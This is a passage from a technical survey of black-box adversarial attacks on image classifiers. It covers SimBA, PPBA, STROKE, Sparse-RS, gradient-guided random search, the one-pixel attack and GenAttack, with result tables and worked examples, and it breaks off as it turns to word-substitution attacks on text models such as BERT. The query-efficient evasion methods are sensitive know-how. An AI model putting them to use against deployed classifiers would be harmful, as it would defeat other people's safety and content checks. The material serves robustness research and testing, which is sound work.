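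| New value | Average queries | Average fall in margin | Fall per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, within the limit | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Step of 0.02 | 1.5 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Step of 0.2, to the extreme | 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.53 |

Half of the random values move the value in the wrong direction, and the other half move it by only 0.1 on average. Further draws at the same position help less and less, and once the value is 90% of the way to the better extreme, only 5% of draws improve on it.

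Small steps are safer if a larger one might overshoot, making the margin fall and then rise again. Overshooting seems to be uncommon on image networks. Guo and colleagues moved an ImageNet picture by increasing amounts along random directions. The probability of the correct class usually kept falling, and the average fall was almost proportional to the step size, although along a few directions the probability eventually began to rise.

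### Why extremes suit an l-infinity limit

In a linear model with weights w₁, …, wₙ, moving every position to its better extreme lowers the margin by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), or 11.3ε in the eight-position example. No other perturbation within an l-infinity limit of ε lowers it more, because the limit applies to each position separately, so moving one position further doesn't reduce how far the others can move. The allowed perturbations form a box, and the best one for a linear model is always at a corner. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, describes both the Parsimonious attack and Square Attack as searches among these corners.

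An l2 limit applies to all positions together, so the important ones should change more. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* derives the smallest l2 change that brings a linear margin to zero, in which each position changes in proportion to its weight. The table compares this change with an equal change at every position in the eight-position example.

| | Equal changes | Changes proportional to weight |
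|---|---|---|
| Size of change at position 1 (weight 4) | 0.133 | 0.196 |
| Size of change at position 8 (weight 0.1) | 0.133 | 0.005 |
| l-infinity | 0.133 | 0.196 |
| l2 | 0.375 | 0.271 |

Wang and colleagues measured how often attacks change values by the maximum allowed amount. They examined 1,000 adversarial examples made with a limit of 4/255 by AutoAttack, a combination of strong attacks that mostly use gradients. On CIFAR-10, 70.43% of the changes were at plus or minus the limit, compared with only 42.23% on ImageNet. The paper's main text gives the 70.43% figure without naming the dataset, and the ImageNet figure is in the appendix.

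An even spread over the nine whole brightness levels from −4 to 4 would have put 22% of the changes at the extremes. Extremes are therefore common on both datasets, but on ImageNet most changes were smaller. These shares may overstate how much extremes matter, because AutoAttack's gradient steps use mainly the sign of the slope and then clip the result at the limit. That pushes values to the limit even when the last part of the move makes little difference.

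### SimBA: one fixed step per direction

SimBA, the attack by Guo and colleagues, uses a fixed step size and a list of directions. A direction is a pattern of change with an l2 length of 1, and the simplest kind changes a single colour value. All the directions are orthogonal, which means that multiplying any two of them position by position and adding up the products gives zero. The attack works like this:

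1. Draw a random direction that the search has not used before.
2. Add s times this direction to the image, and keep the result if the probability of the correct class falls.
3. Otherwise, subtract s times the direction instead, and keep that result if the probability falls.
4. If neither change helps, leave the image as it was. Repeat until the model makes an error.

Guo and colleagues report an average of 1.4 to 1.5 queries per update. If adding a direction works half the time, half of the directions take one query and half take two, which gives an average of 1.5.

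Because the directions are orthogonal, the searcher knows in advance how large the perturbation can become. After T directions, the perturbation is δ = α₁q₁ + … + α_Tq_T, where each q is a direction and each α is s, −s or 0. Squaring the length normally produces cross terms between different directions, but here they are all zero. This leaves

‖δ‖² = α₁² + … + α_T² ≤ Ts²,

so the l2 length is at most s√T. With the step of 0.2 that Guo and colleagues used, 25 steps give a length of at most 1, 100 steps at most 2, and 400 steps at most 4. If all the steps had gone in the same direction, 100 of them would have given a length of 20.

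Smaller steps take more queries but, by the same bound, give a shorter perturbation. Suppose every step lowers the score in proportion to its size, and 100 steps of 0.2 are enough for an error. Halving the step size to 0.1 raises the number of steps to 200 and doubles the number of queries, but it shortens the final perturbation by 29%, from 2 to 1.41.

In practice, the perturbations are shorter than the bound. SimBA averaged 1,665 queries on ImageNet, which corresponds to about 1,150 directions and a bound of 6.8, but the average length was 3.98. One reason is that a direction adds nothing to the length if neither sign helps.

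### Single pixels or waves across the image

SimBA can also use directions that change the whole image. The discrete cosine transform describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, from slow changes in brightness across the picture to fine detail. The patterns are orthogonal, so the same bound applies. The low-frequency version starts with the slowest eighth of the patterns and adds more only if it has tried all of those.

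Slow waves move neighbouring pixels together, which helps even when the l2 length is fixed, for the same reason as in Square Attack. If the score has the same slope in each of 100 colour values, spreading a step of length s evenly over them moves each by only s/10 but changes the score ten times as much as a step of length s in one of them.

Guo and colleagues compared the two kinds of direction on an ImageNet network:

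| | Single colour values | Low-frequency waves |
|---|---|---|
| Directions that help in at least one sign | 73% | 98% |
| Untargeted, median queries | 944 | 582 |
| Untargeted, average l2 | 3.98 | 3.06 |
| Untargeted, success rate | 98.6% | 97.8% |
| Targeted, median queries | 7,038 | 4,854 |
| Targeted, average queries | 7,899 | 8,824 |
| Targeted, success rate | 100% | 96.5% |

Waves are faster on a typical image but fail more often. In the targeted test, they failed on about 2.5% of images after 60,000 queries according to the paper's text, or 3.5% according to its table. Low-frequency changes may be unable to cause a suitable error on some images. Waves also gave no advantage on the small images of CIFAR-10, where they needed 353 queries on average, compared with 322 for changes to single colour values.

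Wave steps can also be too small to store in an image file. On a 224-by-224 image, a step of length 0.2 changes no colour value by more than 0.0018, less than half of one brightness level in an ordinary file. Saving the image would round the first step away, so a searcher who can only upload files needs larger steps.

Waves have an advantage beyond reducing the number of directions to search. Li, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack*, restricted the gradient-estimation attack by Ilyas and colleagues to low-frequency patterns, cutting the search from 150,528 dimensions to about 1,500. This raised its success rate on the ResNet-50 network within 2,000 queries from 52.0% to 79.2%, while using a random projection instead gave 50.7%.

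### Steps that cannot be undone

SimBA never reuses a direction, so it cannot reverse a harmful step or take a second step in a direction that works well. In the eight-position example, steps of 0.05 could lower the margin by at most 0.05 × 11.3 = 0.565, to 0.935. SimBA would then run out of directions, although changing every position by 0.133 is enough to bring the margin to zero.

PPBA, the attack by Li and colleagues, allows both. In each round, it chooses for every low-frequency pattern whether to add a small step, subtract one or do nothing. It tests all these choices together with one query and keeps them if the score improves. The probability of each option is proportional to how often it has been part of an improvement when tried. For example, if adding has been part of an improvement in 30% of its trials for a pattern, doing nothing in 20% and subtracting in 10%, their probabilities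 are 50%, 33% and 17%.

The table compares PPBA with the low-frequency version of SimBA on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with at most 2,000 queries each. The averages include failed attacks.

| Limit | Network | SimBA, success | Average queries | PPBA, success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2 of 5 | ResNet-50 | 87.0% | 779 | 84.8% | 668 |
| l2 of 5 | VGG-16 | 88.5% | 722 | 90.3% | 548 |
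| l2 of 5 | Inception-v3 | 61.2% | 1,181 | 65.3% | 1,051 |
| l-infinity of 0.05 | ResNet-50 | 88.4% | 797 | 96.6% | 481 |
| l-infinity of 0.05 | VGG-16 | 91.9% | 667 | 98.2% | 367 |
| l-infinity of 0.05 | Inception-v3 | 64.2% | 1,190 | 67.9% | 1,026 |

PPBA uses fewer queries than SimBA in every case, and this seems to be due more to learning from earlier rounds than to reversing steps. Li and colleagues also tested a version that can reverse steps but ignores past results. Under the l2 limit on ResNet-50, it succeeded on 82.9% of images and averaged 790 queries, slightly worse than SimBA. The gap between PPBA and SimBA is larger under the l-infinity limit, partly because Guo and colleagues designed SimBA to keep the l2 length small.

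### Coloured rectangles

*STROKE* (October 2026) makes changes that are easy to see but cover little of the image. Each one is a thin rectangle, usually 24 pixels long and one or two pixels wide, with a random centre, angle and colour. The attack has two phases:

1. Draw 25 random rectangles, test each with a query, and add the best one to the image. Repeat until the rectangles cover 1% or 2% of the picture on average.
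2. Remove one rectangle, test 25 replacements, and keep the best if it improves on the original. Then do the same with the next rectangle.

On a 224-by-224 image, a rectangle of 24 by 2 pixels covers about 0.1% of the picture, so reaching 2% takes about 21 non-overlapping rectangles and 525 queries. The second phase lets the search correct early choices. Adding it raised the success rate on ResNet-50 from 64.0% to 84.6% at the 1% setting, and from 95.6% to 99.4% at 2%.

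The STROKE paper compares its attack with Patch-RS, which moves and recolours a single patch, and IMPACT, which evolves several irregular patches. All three attacks ran on the same ResNet-50 images and hardware, at the 2% setting and with up to 10,000 queries.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| STROKE | 98.4% | 796 | 0.22 |
| IMPACT | 95.8% | 839 | 22.53 |
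| Patch-RS | 92.4% | 1,557 | 0.77 |

The difference in speed is large, but the success rates are not strictly comparable. STROKE's 2% coverage limit applies to the average over all images in a batch, including those on which the attack has already succeeded and stopped adding rectangles. The hardest images can therefore get much more than 2%. For example, if 90% of images stopped at 0.5% coverage, the other 10% could reach 15.5% before the average hit 2%, unless the cap on the number of rectangles stopped them first.

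On ResNet-50, random colours had a success rate of 98.4%, compared with 95.2% for white alone. White is only one of the eight extreme colours, so this doesn't show that random values are better than extremes.

The evidence is mixed on whether long shapes work better. Rectangles of 18 by 2 pixels succeeded on 99.4% of images, compared with 93.0% for 6-by-6 squares. But circles of about the same area also beat the squares, succeeding on 96.8% of images with half as many queries. On a vision transformer, ellipses did slightly better than rectangles.

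STROKE also succeeded on every image against two adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, averaging 381 and 243 queries, fewer than against the ordinary network. Their training covered only perturbations with an l2 norm of up to 3 or an l-infinity norm of up to 4/255, whereas a rectangle can turn a black pixel white. In a small physical test with a phone camera, the attack's success rate fell from 99% to 46%.

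### Directions learned from another model

Cosine waves are the same for every model, but *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (April 2026) learns its directions from a surrogate model. The argument for this starts from the fact that a network is roughly linear near a given input. The smallest l2 change that lets one class overtake another then points along the difference between the gradients of their scores. With 1,000 classes, all such changes lie in a space of at most 1,000 dimensions, although the image has 150,528 colour values.

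The paper measures a different kind of simplicity. It treats each colour layer of the perturbation as a grid of numbers and breaks it into simple patterns, each made from one row and one column. Keeping the strongest 20% of these patterns and dropping the rest raised the median l2 distance only from 2.27 to 2.44. This suggests that adversarial perturbations have a simple structure, but it doesn't follow from the argument about gradients, because a combination of 1,000 gradients can still form a complicated grid.

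The searcher can't see the target's gradients, so the searcher computes gradients on a surrogate model for up to 9,000 images, giving more weight to the parts of each image that matter most to the surrogate's decision. The searcher then trains an autoencoder on these gradients. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input to a short list of numbers and reconstructs the input from that list. To get a new direction, the searcher draws a short random list and runs the second half of the autoencoder on it. An existing attack then uses these directions instead of random noise.

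The table shows the median l2 distances that HopSkipJump, a label-only attack, reached on 100 images per network.

| Target | Ordinary directions | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| Bird species, ResNet-50 | 2.64 | 0.82 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet | 2.05 | 1.40 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 1.63 | 1.07 |
| Car models, ResNet-34 | 2.94 | 2.51 |

On the bird network, the ordinary attack took about 10,000 queries to reduce accuracy to 66% at an l2 limit of 2, while the attack with learned directions took fewer than 1,000. The surrogate's images don't have to resemble the target's. Against another bird network, trained from scratch, the median distance was 1.81 with ordinary directions, 0.58 with directions learned from ImageNet pictures and 0.75 with directions learned from photographs of faces.

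Directions from a standard linear compression method did about as well as random noise, so the autoencoder seems to matter. But the main experiments don't include cosine waves, which also reduce the number of dimensions and need neither a surrogate nor extra images.

### Changing the image inside a diffusion model

A searcher can also change a compressed description of the image, called a latent, instead of its pixels. Diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion create pictures by removing noise from a latent in a series of steps. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses this process to find adversarial examples. The method converts the seed into a latent, makes it noisier by running the last five of 20 denoising steps in reverse, and then has the model remove the noise again.

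Before the first denoising step and after each one, a score-based attack can change every number in the latent by up to 0.1, querying the target with the decoded image. These six rounds of 120 queries take at most 720 queries in total. Later denoising steps tend to turn the changes into natural-looking texture. There is no limit on how much the pixels of the final image can change.

Chen and colleagues tried six attacks on the latent. The table shows the average accuracy of eleven networks under four of them. Without an attack, the average was 89.4%.

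| Attack on the latent | What it changes | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| ZOsignSGD | All the numbers, using an estimated gradient | 12.1% |
| SignHunter | All the numbers, flipping the direction of whole blocks | 14.3% |
| Square Attack | One square region at a time | 24.1% |
| SimBA | One number at a time | 70.8% |

SimBA does badly because it runs out of queries. At 1.5 queries per direction, it can test only about 80 numbers in each round. SignHunter also keeps only the changes that improve the score, but it moves many numbers at once and does nearly as well as the gradient estimate. With so few queries, how many numbers the search moves at once seems to matter more than whether it estimates a gradient.

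The best earlier attack in the comparison, which built its images on surrogates without querying the target, left the target with 17.7% accuracy. Its images were also less realistic by FID, which measures how far the statistics of a set of images are from those of real photographs. They scored 72.0, compared with 59.6 for ZOsignSGD on the latent and 57.8 for the unaltered images.

Steering the denoising towards the target's second-choice class strengthens the attack further. At the strongest setting, accuracy fell from 12.1% to 6.1%, while FID rose to 67.4. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the steering can add features of that second class to the picture. Some of the target's new answers may therefore be partly right, and FID can't detect this because it doesn't measure whether each picture still shows its original subject.

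## Keeping or discarding a change: greedy search, swaps and populations

Most of the attacks described so far are greedy, so the current input's score never gets worse, as long as the model always gives the same input the same score. The searcher can therefore use unreliable guesses about where and how to change the input.

A greedy search can get stuck. Suppose the current input has a margin of 0.30. Changing one pixel raises the margin to 0.34 and changing another raises it to 0.33, but changing both lowers it to −0.05 because the two changes interact. A search that changes one pixel at a time rejects both changes and misses the error. A search could find it by changing both pixels in one step, sometimes accepting a worse score, starting again elsewhere, or working on several inputs at once.

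Some greedy searches, such as the one by Zarzecki and Arabas, also keep changes that leave the score the same. This helps when rounding hides small improvements, but rounding can also hide harmful changes, which the search then keeps.

### What the convergence proof promises

Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that a greedy random search eventually reaches a point where the score is nearly flat. They make three assumptions:

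- The score is smooth, meaning that its slope changes by at most a constant L times the distance moved.
- The search has no perturbation limit and no valid range of pixel values to respect.
- The random changes average out to zero, have a bounded average size, and on average have some effect along every possible direction of slope.

The proof works because the greedy rule keeps only changes that lower the score. If a small random change is equally likely to raise or lower the score by s, the score drops by s/2 on average. Curvature can reduce this gain, but its effect shrinks with the square of the step size, so it matters little for short steps. The score therefore keeps falling while the slope is steep. Since it can't fall forever, the slope must become small at some point.

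For a search of T steps with step size γ/√T, the smallest expected slope along the way is at most

(2 / (γC̃√T)) · (g(x₀) − E g(x_T₊₁) + γ²CL/2),

where g is the score and C and C̃ are constants from the third assumption. The total fall in the score is bounded, so halving the guaranteed slope takes about four times as many steps.

The search may still fail to find an error, because the flat point may be a poor local optimum where the model is still right. The formula also doesn't give a usable query budget, because nobody knows the constants for a real network. Many networks have kinks, which break the smoothness assumption, and real attacks have perturbation limits.

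The proof doesn't cover the recommended version of Square Attack either, because of the checkerboard patterns described earlier. A version that draws a separate direction for each value satisfies the third assumption but needs about twice as many queries. The theorem also requires shorter steps when the planned search is longer, whereas Square Attack always moves a value from one extreme to the other.

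### Sparse-RS: swapping changed pixels for new ones

Under an l0 limit, a search that adds one change at a time can use up its allowance on poor early choices. Croce and colleagues avoid this in Sparse-RS, the random-swap search that outperformed CornerSearch. In more detail, it works like this:

1. Choose as many random pixels as the limit allows, and set each to one of the eight extreme colours at random.
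2. Restore some of the changed pixels to their original colours, and give random extreme colours to the same number of new pixels.
3. Keep the new set if the margin falls. Otherwise, return to the old set.
4. Repeat with fewer swaps as the search proceeds.

With 50 changed pixels and a budget of 10,000 queries, the search starts by swapping about eight pixels at a time, then four after 50 queries, three after 200, two after 1,000, and one from 4,000 onwards. Large early swaps can change pixels together in ways that a one-pixel search would miss. Later, when most of the changed pixels are useful, a large swap would probably remove more good pixels than it added.

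Croce and colleagues report these results on ImageNet. They count each failed search as having used the full query limit, which is 10,000 for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones.

| Goal | Pixels changed | Network | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 50 | VGG | 97.6% | 737 | 88 |
| Any error | 50 | ResNet | 94.6% | 1,176 | 150 |
| Any error | 150 | VGG | 100% | 171 | 25 |
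| Any error | 150 | ResNet | 100% | 359 | 49 |
| Chosen class | 150 | VGG | 98.2% | 9,895 | 4,914 |
| Chosen class | 150 | ResNet | 95.6% | 14,470 | 6,960 |

The best competing method that estimated gradients from queries succeeded on only 49.1% and 38.0% of images when changing 50 pixels. Sparse-RS even beat a version of PGD that used the true gradient. VGG was wrong on 98.2% of images under Sparse-RS and 87.0% under PGD. Croce and colleagues attribute this to the l0 limit, under which each pixel is either changed or not, a choice that methods moving in small continuous steps handle badly.

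The same framework works for a square patch. Each query tests either a new location or new contents for the patch, and the greedy rule keeps any change that helps. With a patch of 20 by 20 pixels, 0.8% of the picture, the attack succeeded on 87.8% of images against VGG and 79.5% against ResNet. The best earlier black-box attacks in the comparison reached 55.1% and 49.0%.

### What the greedy rule contributes

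*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (November 2026) uses a simple model to show how much the acceptance rule matters. An image has 1,024 pixels, of which 50 are helpful, and the attack changes a set of 20 at a time. Each helpful pixel in the set lowers the margin by the same amount, and the others have no effect. The attack succeeds once the set contains at least ten helpful pixels.

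A greedy search that swaps one random pixel at a time keeps a swap only if it replaces an unhelpful pixel with a helpful one. If the set has no helpful pixels yet, the chance of such a swap is 50/1,004, so finding the first helpful pixel takes about 20 steps. With nine helpful pixels, the chance is 11/20 × 41/1,004, or 2.2%, so finding the tenth takes about 45 more steps. Finding all ten takes about 300 steps in total.

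A blind search that accepts every swap loses helpful pixels as easily as it gains them, so each set of 20 pixels it tests is no better than a random draw. The paper calculates that the chance of success, meaning a set with at least ten helpful pixels, is at most about one in 70 million per step. The exact chance for a random set is about one in 250 million.

The greedy search also saves steps because it can succeed before all 20 places hold helpful pixels. By the same calculation, filling all 20 would take about 2,070 steps, including about 650 for the last place alone.

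This model assumes that effects add up, which favours greedy search because the search can't get stuck. To check this on real networks, the experimenters compared the effect of a swap with the sum of the effects of adding one pixel and removing the other. The correlation was 0.95 to 1.00, which strongly supports the assumption for single swaps but doesn't rule out important interactions among larger groups of pixels.

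The paper also has evidence from real networks. Its attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), makes swaps like those of Sparse-RS but uses the target's gradient to choose pixels and colours, so it is not a black-box attack. Its experiments can still separate the benefit of good proposals from the benefit of the acceptance rule. The table shows the share of all test images that five CIFAR-10 networks still classified correctly, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. The attack could change 5 pixels on the ordinary network and 20 on the others.

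| Network's training | GRS | GRS accepting every change | Greedy search without the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.0% | 17.5% | 7.1% |
| Against l-infinity attacks (Gowal) | 4.6% | 26.1% | 7.5% |
| Against l-infinity attacks (Sehwag) | 5.0% | 25.6% | 10.1% |
| Against l2 attacks (Sehwag) | 6.4% | 24.4% | 12.2% |
| Against few-pixel attacks (sTRADES) | 58.0% | 87.2% | 61.8% |

Dropping the greedy rule weakens the attack far more than dropping the gradient, although the comparison exaggerates the difference because the experimenters designed the proposals for a greedy search. Sparse projected gradient descent (sPGD), an attack built to accept every step, left 9.4% on the Gowal network instead of 26.1%. Accepting every step is riskiest when the gradient is misleading, as on sTRADES, where the two versions of sPGD left 84.0% and 80.5%.

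The measurements also suggest that greedy searches slow down well before they get stuck. The paper estimates how often a random single swap would improve the margin on images that the attack had not yet broken just before step 1,000. The averages were 0.9% to 1.8% on nine robust CIFAR-10 networks and 9% to 16% on four robust ImageNet networks.

### How closely to follow a ranking

In each step, GRS uses the gradient to predict how much changing each unchanged pixel would lower the margin and how much each changed pixel is contributing. It samples pixels to add and remove, sets the new ones to the extreme colours that the gradient favours, and queries the model with the result. It uses only the true score to decide whether to keep the swap.

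A temperature parameter, T, controls how closely the draw follows the ranking. GRS rescales the predictions to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then draws each pixel with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where z is its rescaled prediction. A pixel with z = 3 is 20 times as likely to be drawn as one with z = 0 when T = 1, but about twice as likely when T = 4.

A high temperature limits the damage from a bad ranking. The paper proves that the search accepts proposals at least exp(μ/T − log Z) times as often as with random draws, where μ is the average z of the moves that would actually help and Z is the average of exp(z/T) over all moves. Suppose the predictions follow a normal distribution and the ranking is misleading, with μ = −0.5. At T = 4, the search still accepts proposals at least 86% as often as with random draws. At T = 1, the guarantee falls to 37%.

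The best temperature differed between adding and removing pixels. On two robust ImageNet networks, the top 0.1% of candidates for addition were predicted to lower the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but adding them raised it by 0.02 to 0.05. The pixels with the steepest slopes had the least linear effects. Predictions were much better for removals. Their rank correlation with the true effect was 0.63 to 0.65 on the four robust ImageNet networks, compared with 0.06 to 0.12 for additions.

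GRS therefore uses a temperature of 4 for additions and 1 for removals. In the tests used to choose these settings, lowering the addition temperature to 1 raised the share of images the attack failed to break from 7.4% to 13.0% on one ImageNet network and from 7.8% to 11.0% on another.

A black-box searcher would have to take the ranking from a surrogate, which is even more reason to follow it loosely. In the paper's test of a rigid order, GreedyPixel had the target's own gradient but could change only the 20 highest-ranked pixels. It left nine robust CIFAR-10 networks with 48% to 69% accuracy, whereas GRS left them with 3% to 12%. The test is harsh, since GreedyPixel normally works through the whole image, but it shows how much weaker an attack can be when it cannot replace a poor choice.

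### Barring recently tried pixels

The gradient and the pixel ranking stay the same until GRS accepts a swap, so without a safeguard the search would keep proposing the same few high-ranked pixels after they had failed. GRS therefore bars each pixel it has just proposed to add or remove until it accepts a swap or too few pixels remain. Optimisation researchers call the list of barred pixels a tabu list.

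Without the tabu list, GRS left 1.1 to 2.0 percentage points more images unbroken on three robust ImageNet networks, and 4.0 points more on sTRADES. On the other networks tested, the difference was at most 0.4 points.

The list also determines whether the gradient ranking is worth using for additions. On the two ImageNet networks used for tuning, loosely following the ranking beat random additions by 1.4 and 0.2 points with the list, but did worse by 1.2 and 1.0 points without it.

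### One search against an ensemble

Researchers usually measure robustness to few-pixel changes with sparse-AutoAttack, an ensemble of Sparse-RS and two versions of sPGD. The ensemble succeeds on an image if any of the three attacks does. The table compares it with GRS, again by the share of images that the network still classifies correctly.

| Network | Pixels | Better sPGD | Sparse-RS | Ensemble | GRS |
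|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 5 | 8.7% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, l2-trained (Sehwag) | 20 | 5.8% | 10.9% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | 20 | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 50 | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| ImageNet, robust XCiT transformer | 50 | 30.5% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% |

Across the 18 main settings, GRS was significantly stronger than the ensemble in eight, not significantly different in nine, and weaker in one, the l2-trained Sehwag network. It never did worse than Sparse-RS, and it beat Sparse-RS by 13.9 points on the ImageNet transformer. Sparse-RS is therefore a poor substitute for a gradient attack on some networks, even though it earlier beat white-box methods.

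GRS also needs less computation. If a gradient counts as two forward passes, 10,000 steps of GRS take at most 30,000 passes per image, compared with 70,000 for the ensemble. GRS ran 3.7 to 5.0 times as fast in timing tests, but those tests ran all three members of the ensemble on every image. In ordinary use, the later members run only on images where the earlier ones failed, so the real saving is smaller.

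GRS beats Sparse-RS by 3.4 points on sTRADES, and removing its gradient-based choices makes it weaker. This remains unexplained, because on that network the gradient ranks both additions and removals slightly backwards and picks colours no better than chance.

### The one-pixel attack

A greedy search follows a single input, so it can get stuck in one bad region. A population search works on many inputs at once and uses them to create new ones. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) uses a population method called differential evolution to find a single-pixel change that causes an error. Each candidate is a list of five numbers, two for the pixel's location and three for its new colour.

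The search starts with 400 random candidates. In each generation, it creates one child for every candidate by drawing three members a, b and c and computing a + 0.5(b − c). Suppose the draw gives these members:

| | Column | Row | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 12 | 200 | 40 | 90 |
| b | 20 | 8 | 120 | 100 | 60 |
| c | 14 | 16 | 180 | 60 | 100 |
| Child | 13 | 8 | 170 | 60 | 70 |

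The search then compares the child only with the candidate it would replace and keeps whichever scores better. This applies the greedy rule separately to each of the 400 places in the population. A mediocre candidate in an unexplored part of the image can therefore survive even if the best candidate scores far better, which keeps the population varied. As the candidates gather in one area, the differences between them shrink, so the search takes smaller steps.

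The paper prints the formula with b + c instead of b − c, which is almost certainly a mistake. In this example, the printed formula would put the child at column 27 and row 24 with a red value of 350, above the maximum of 255.

The attack's best-known success rates, 63.5% to 72.9% on three CIFAR-10 networks, overstate its strength. Those tests used a version of the dataset with altered and noisy images, including some that the networks misclassified before the attack. On the original test set, using only correctly classified images, the rates were 22.6% to 35.2%. The later study *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) also counts only attacks on correctly classified images. On ImageNet, changing a single pixel fooled AlexNet on 16.0% of images.

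Su and colleagues also compared differential evolution with random one-pixel changes on the noisy images. Differential evolution did better on all three networks, with the largest gap on VGG16, where it succeeded on 63.5% of images compared with 15.6% for random changes. The paper reports 80,000 evaluations for both methods but also describes the random search as 100 tries per image. If the second figure is right, part of the gap comes from differential evolution's extra queries.

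The evolutionary search averaged 12,400 to 20,000 evaluations on the CIFAR-10 networks. Testing all 1,024 pixels at the eight extreme colours, as CornerSearch does, takes 8,192 queries. When only one pixel can change, the search space is small enough that testing the extremes systematically may well be better.

### GenAttack: selection, crossover and mutation

*GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) uses a genetic algorithm for targeted attacks under an l-infinity limit. The population has only six members, each made by adding random noise to the seed. A member's fitness is the log of the target class's probability minus the log of the other classes' total probability.

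The following example works through one generation with three members, four positions and a limit of 0.1. Each member's chance of selection is the exponential of its fitness divided by the sum of the exponentials for all three members.

| Member | Changes to the seed | Target's probability | Fitness | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08, −0.05, 0.02, −0.09 | 0.20 | −1.39 | 60% |
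| B | −0.03, −0.10, 0.07, 0.04 | 0.10 | −2.20 | 27% |
| C | 0.06, 0.09, −0.08, −0.01 | 0.05 | −2.94 | 13% |

1. **Keep the best.** A passes to the next generation unchanged.
2. **Select parents.** Suppose the draw for the first child gives A and B.
3. **Cross over.** The child takes each value from A with probability 60/(60 + 27), or 69%, and otherwise from B. Suppose it takes only the second from B, giving 0.08, −0.10, 0.02 and −0.09.
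4. **Mutate.** Each value has a small chance of receiving random noise. Suppose the third gains 0.09 and becomes 0.11, which the search clips to 0.10.
5. **Fill the population.** The second child comes from A and C. Suppose it takes its second value from C and doesn't mutate, giving 0.08, 0.09, 0.02 and −0.09.

The searcher then queries both children. If the target's probability is 0.31 for the first and 0.12 for the second, the first child becomes the new best. The second also stays in the population, although it scores worse than A. GenAttack protects only its best member from replacement, whereas differential evolution never replaces any member with a worse one.

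For crossover, the example uses the parents' selection probabilities because the formula printed in the paper would take more values from the weaker parent. That formula divides one parent's fitness by the sum of both, but fitness is negative until the target's probability passes one half. With A and B, only 39% of the values would come from the better parent.

On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 0.05, GenAttack succeeded on 96.5% of images with a median of 804 queries. On the Inception-v3 network, it succeeded on all 100 images tested, with a median of 11,081 queries. A basic version also succeeded every time but needed 97,493 queries. The improved version searches on a coarser grid, and it makes mutations smaller and less frequent whenever the best score has not improved for 100 generations. Alzantot and colleagues don't report how much each of these two changes contributes to the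 roughly ninefold reduction in queries. Smaller mutations help with fine adjustments but make it harder to leave a local optimum.

In their tests, a larger population needed fewer generations but more queries overall, so they settled on six. Even six may be more than the task needs. At the same limit on Inception-v3, the targeted version of Square Attack averaged 4,584 queries while following a single image. The two attacks also propose different kinds of changes, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the population, but it does show that an efficient search doesn't need one.

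A population also cannot make up for a limit that is too tight. Zarzecki and Arabas gave several population methods 500 members and up to 500 generations on a CIFAR-10 network. With an l-infinity limit of 0.01, differential evolution and a genetic algorithm each succeeded in only 2.6% of runs, always on the first try, so evolving the population added nothing. At limits of 0.1 and 0.2, most of the methods fooled the network on more than half of the images.

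### Accepting some losses, or starting again

Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a change that makes the score worse. If a change raises the margin by Δ, the search keeps it with probability exp(−Δ/T), where the temperature T falls as the search proceeds. In the example of the two interacting pixels, the smaller increase in margin is 0.03. The search would accept it 37% of the time at T = 0.03, but only 5% at T = 0.01. Accepting every change, as in the GRS experiment, corresponds to an extremely high temperature, so the poor results of that experiment don't rule out lower temperatures. GRS uses the exponential formula to choose pixels but is strictly greedy about which changes it keeps.

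Restarting is simpler because each run can stay greedy. Andriushchenko and colleagues used 50 runs of 20,000 queries on an MNIST network trained to resist attacks, and counted an image as broken if any run succeeded. This lowered the network's measured robust accuracy to 92.58%, below the 93.33% reached by the best white-box attack. Because the method can use up to a million queries per image, it suits a developer testing their own model better than an attacker paying for each query.

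*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compares restarts with a longer search, using an earlier version of GRS on 13 CIFAR-10 configurations. In nine of them, two runs of 10,000 steps each together broke more images than one run of 23,000 steps, though by at most 1.4 points.

Restarts also help only to a point, because the attack fails on some images in every run. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network with five changed pixels, one run left 5.8% of images correctly classified and two runs left 4.6%. If every image had the same chance of surviving each run, two runs would have left only about 0.3%.

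## Text, source code and other inputs made of discrete parts

Words can't be changed by small amounts the way colour values can, so the searcher has to choose each new word from a list of candidates. Most words in a dictionary would break the grammar or change the meaning. An l-infinity limit helps little, because words have no natural scale. An l0 limit still works, but it doesn't protect the meaning. Replacing "superb" with "awful" can turn a good review into a bad one, and a model that then changes its answer is right. Text searches therefore also need checks on grammar and meaning.

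Candidate lists make the search space finite, but it is still far too large to search exhaustively. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, calculate that a text of W words with T substitutes for each has (T + 1)^W − 1 possible variants. For a nine-word sentence with ten substitutes per word, that is about 2.4 billion.

### Ranking words by deletion

The standard method has two stages. The searcher first ranks the words by how much the model's score falls when each one is missing, then tries substitutes in that order. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced the best-known version, TextFooler. For a text X with correct class Y, the importance of a word w is

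I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w),

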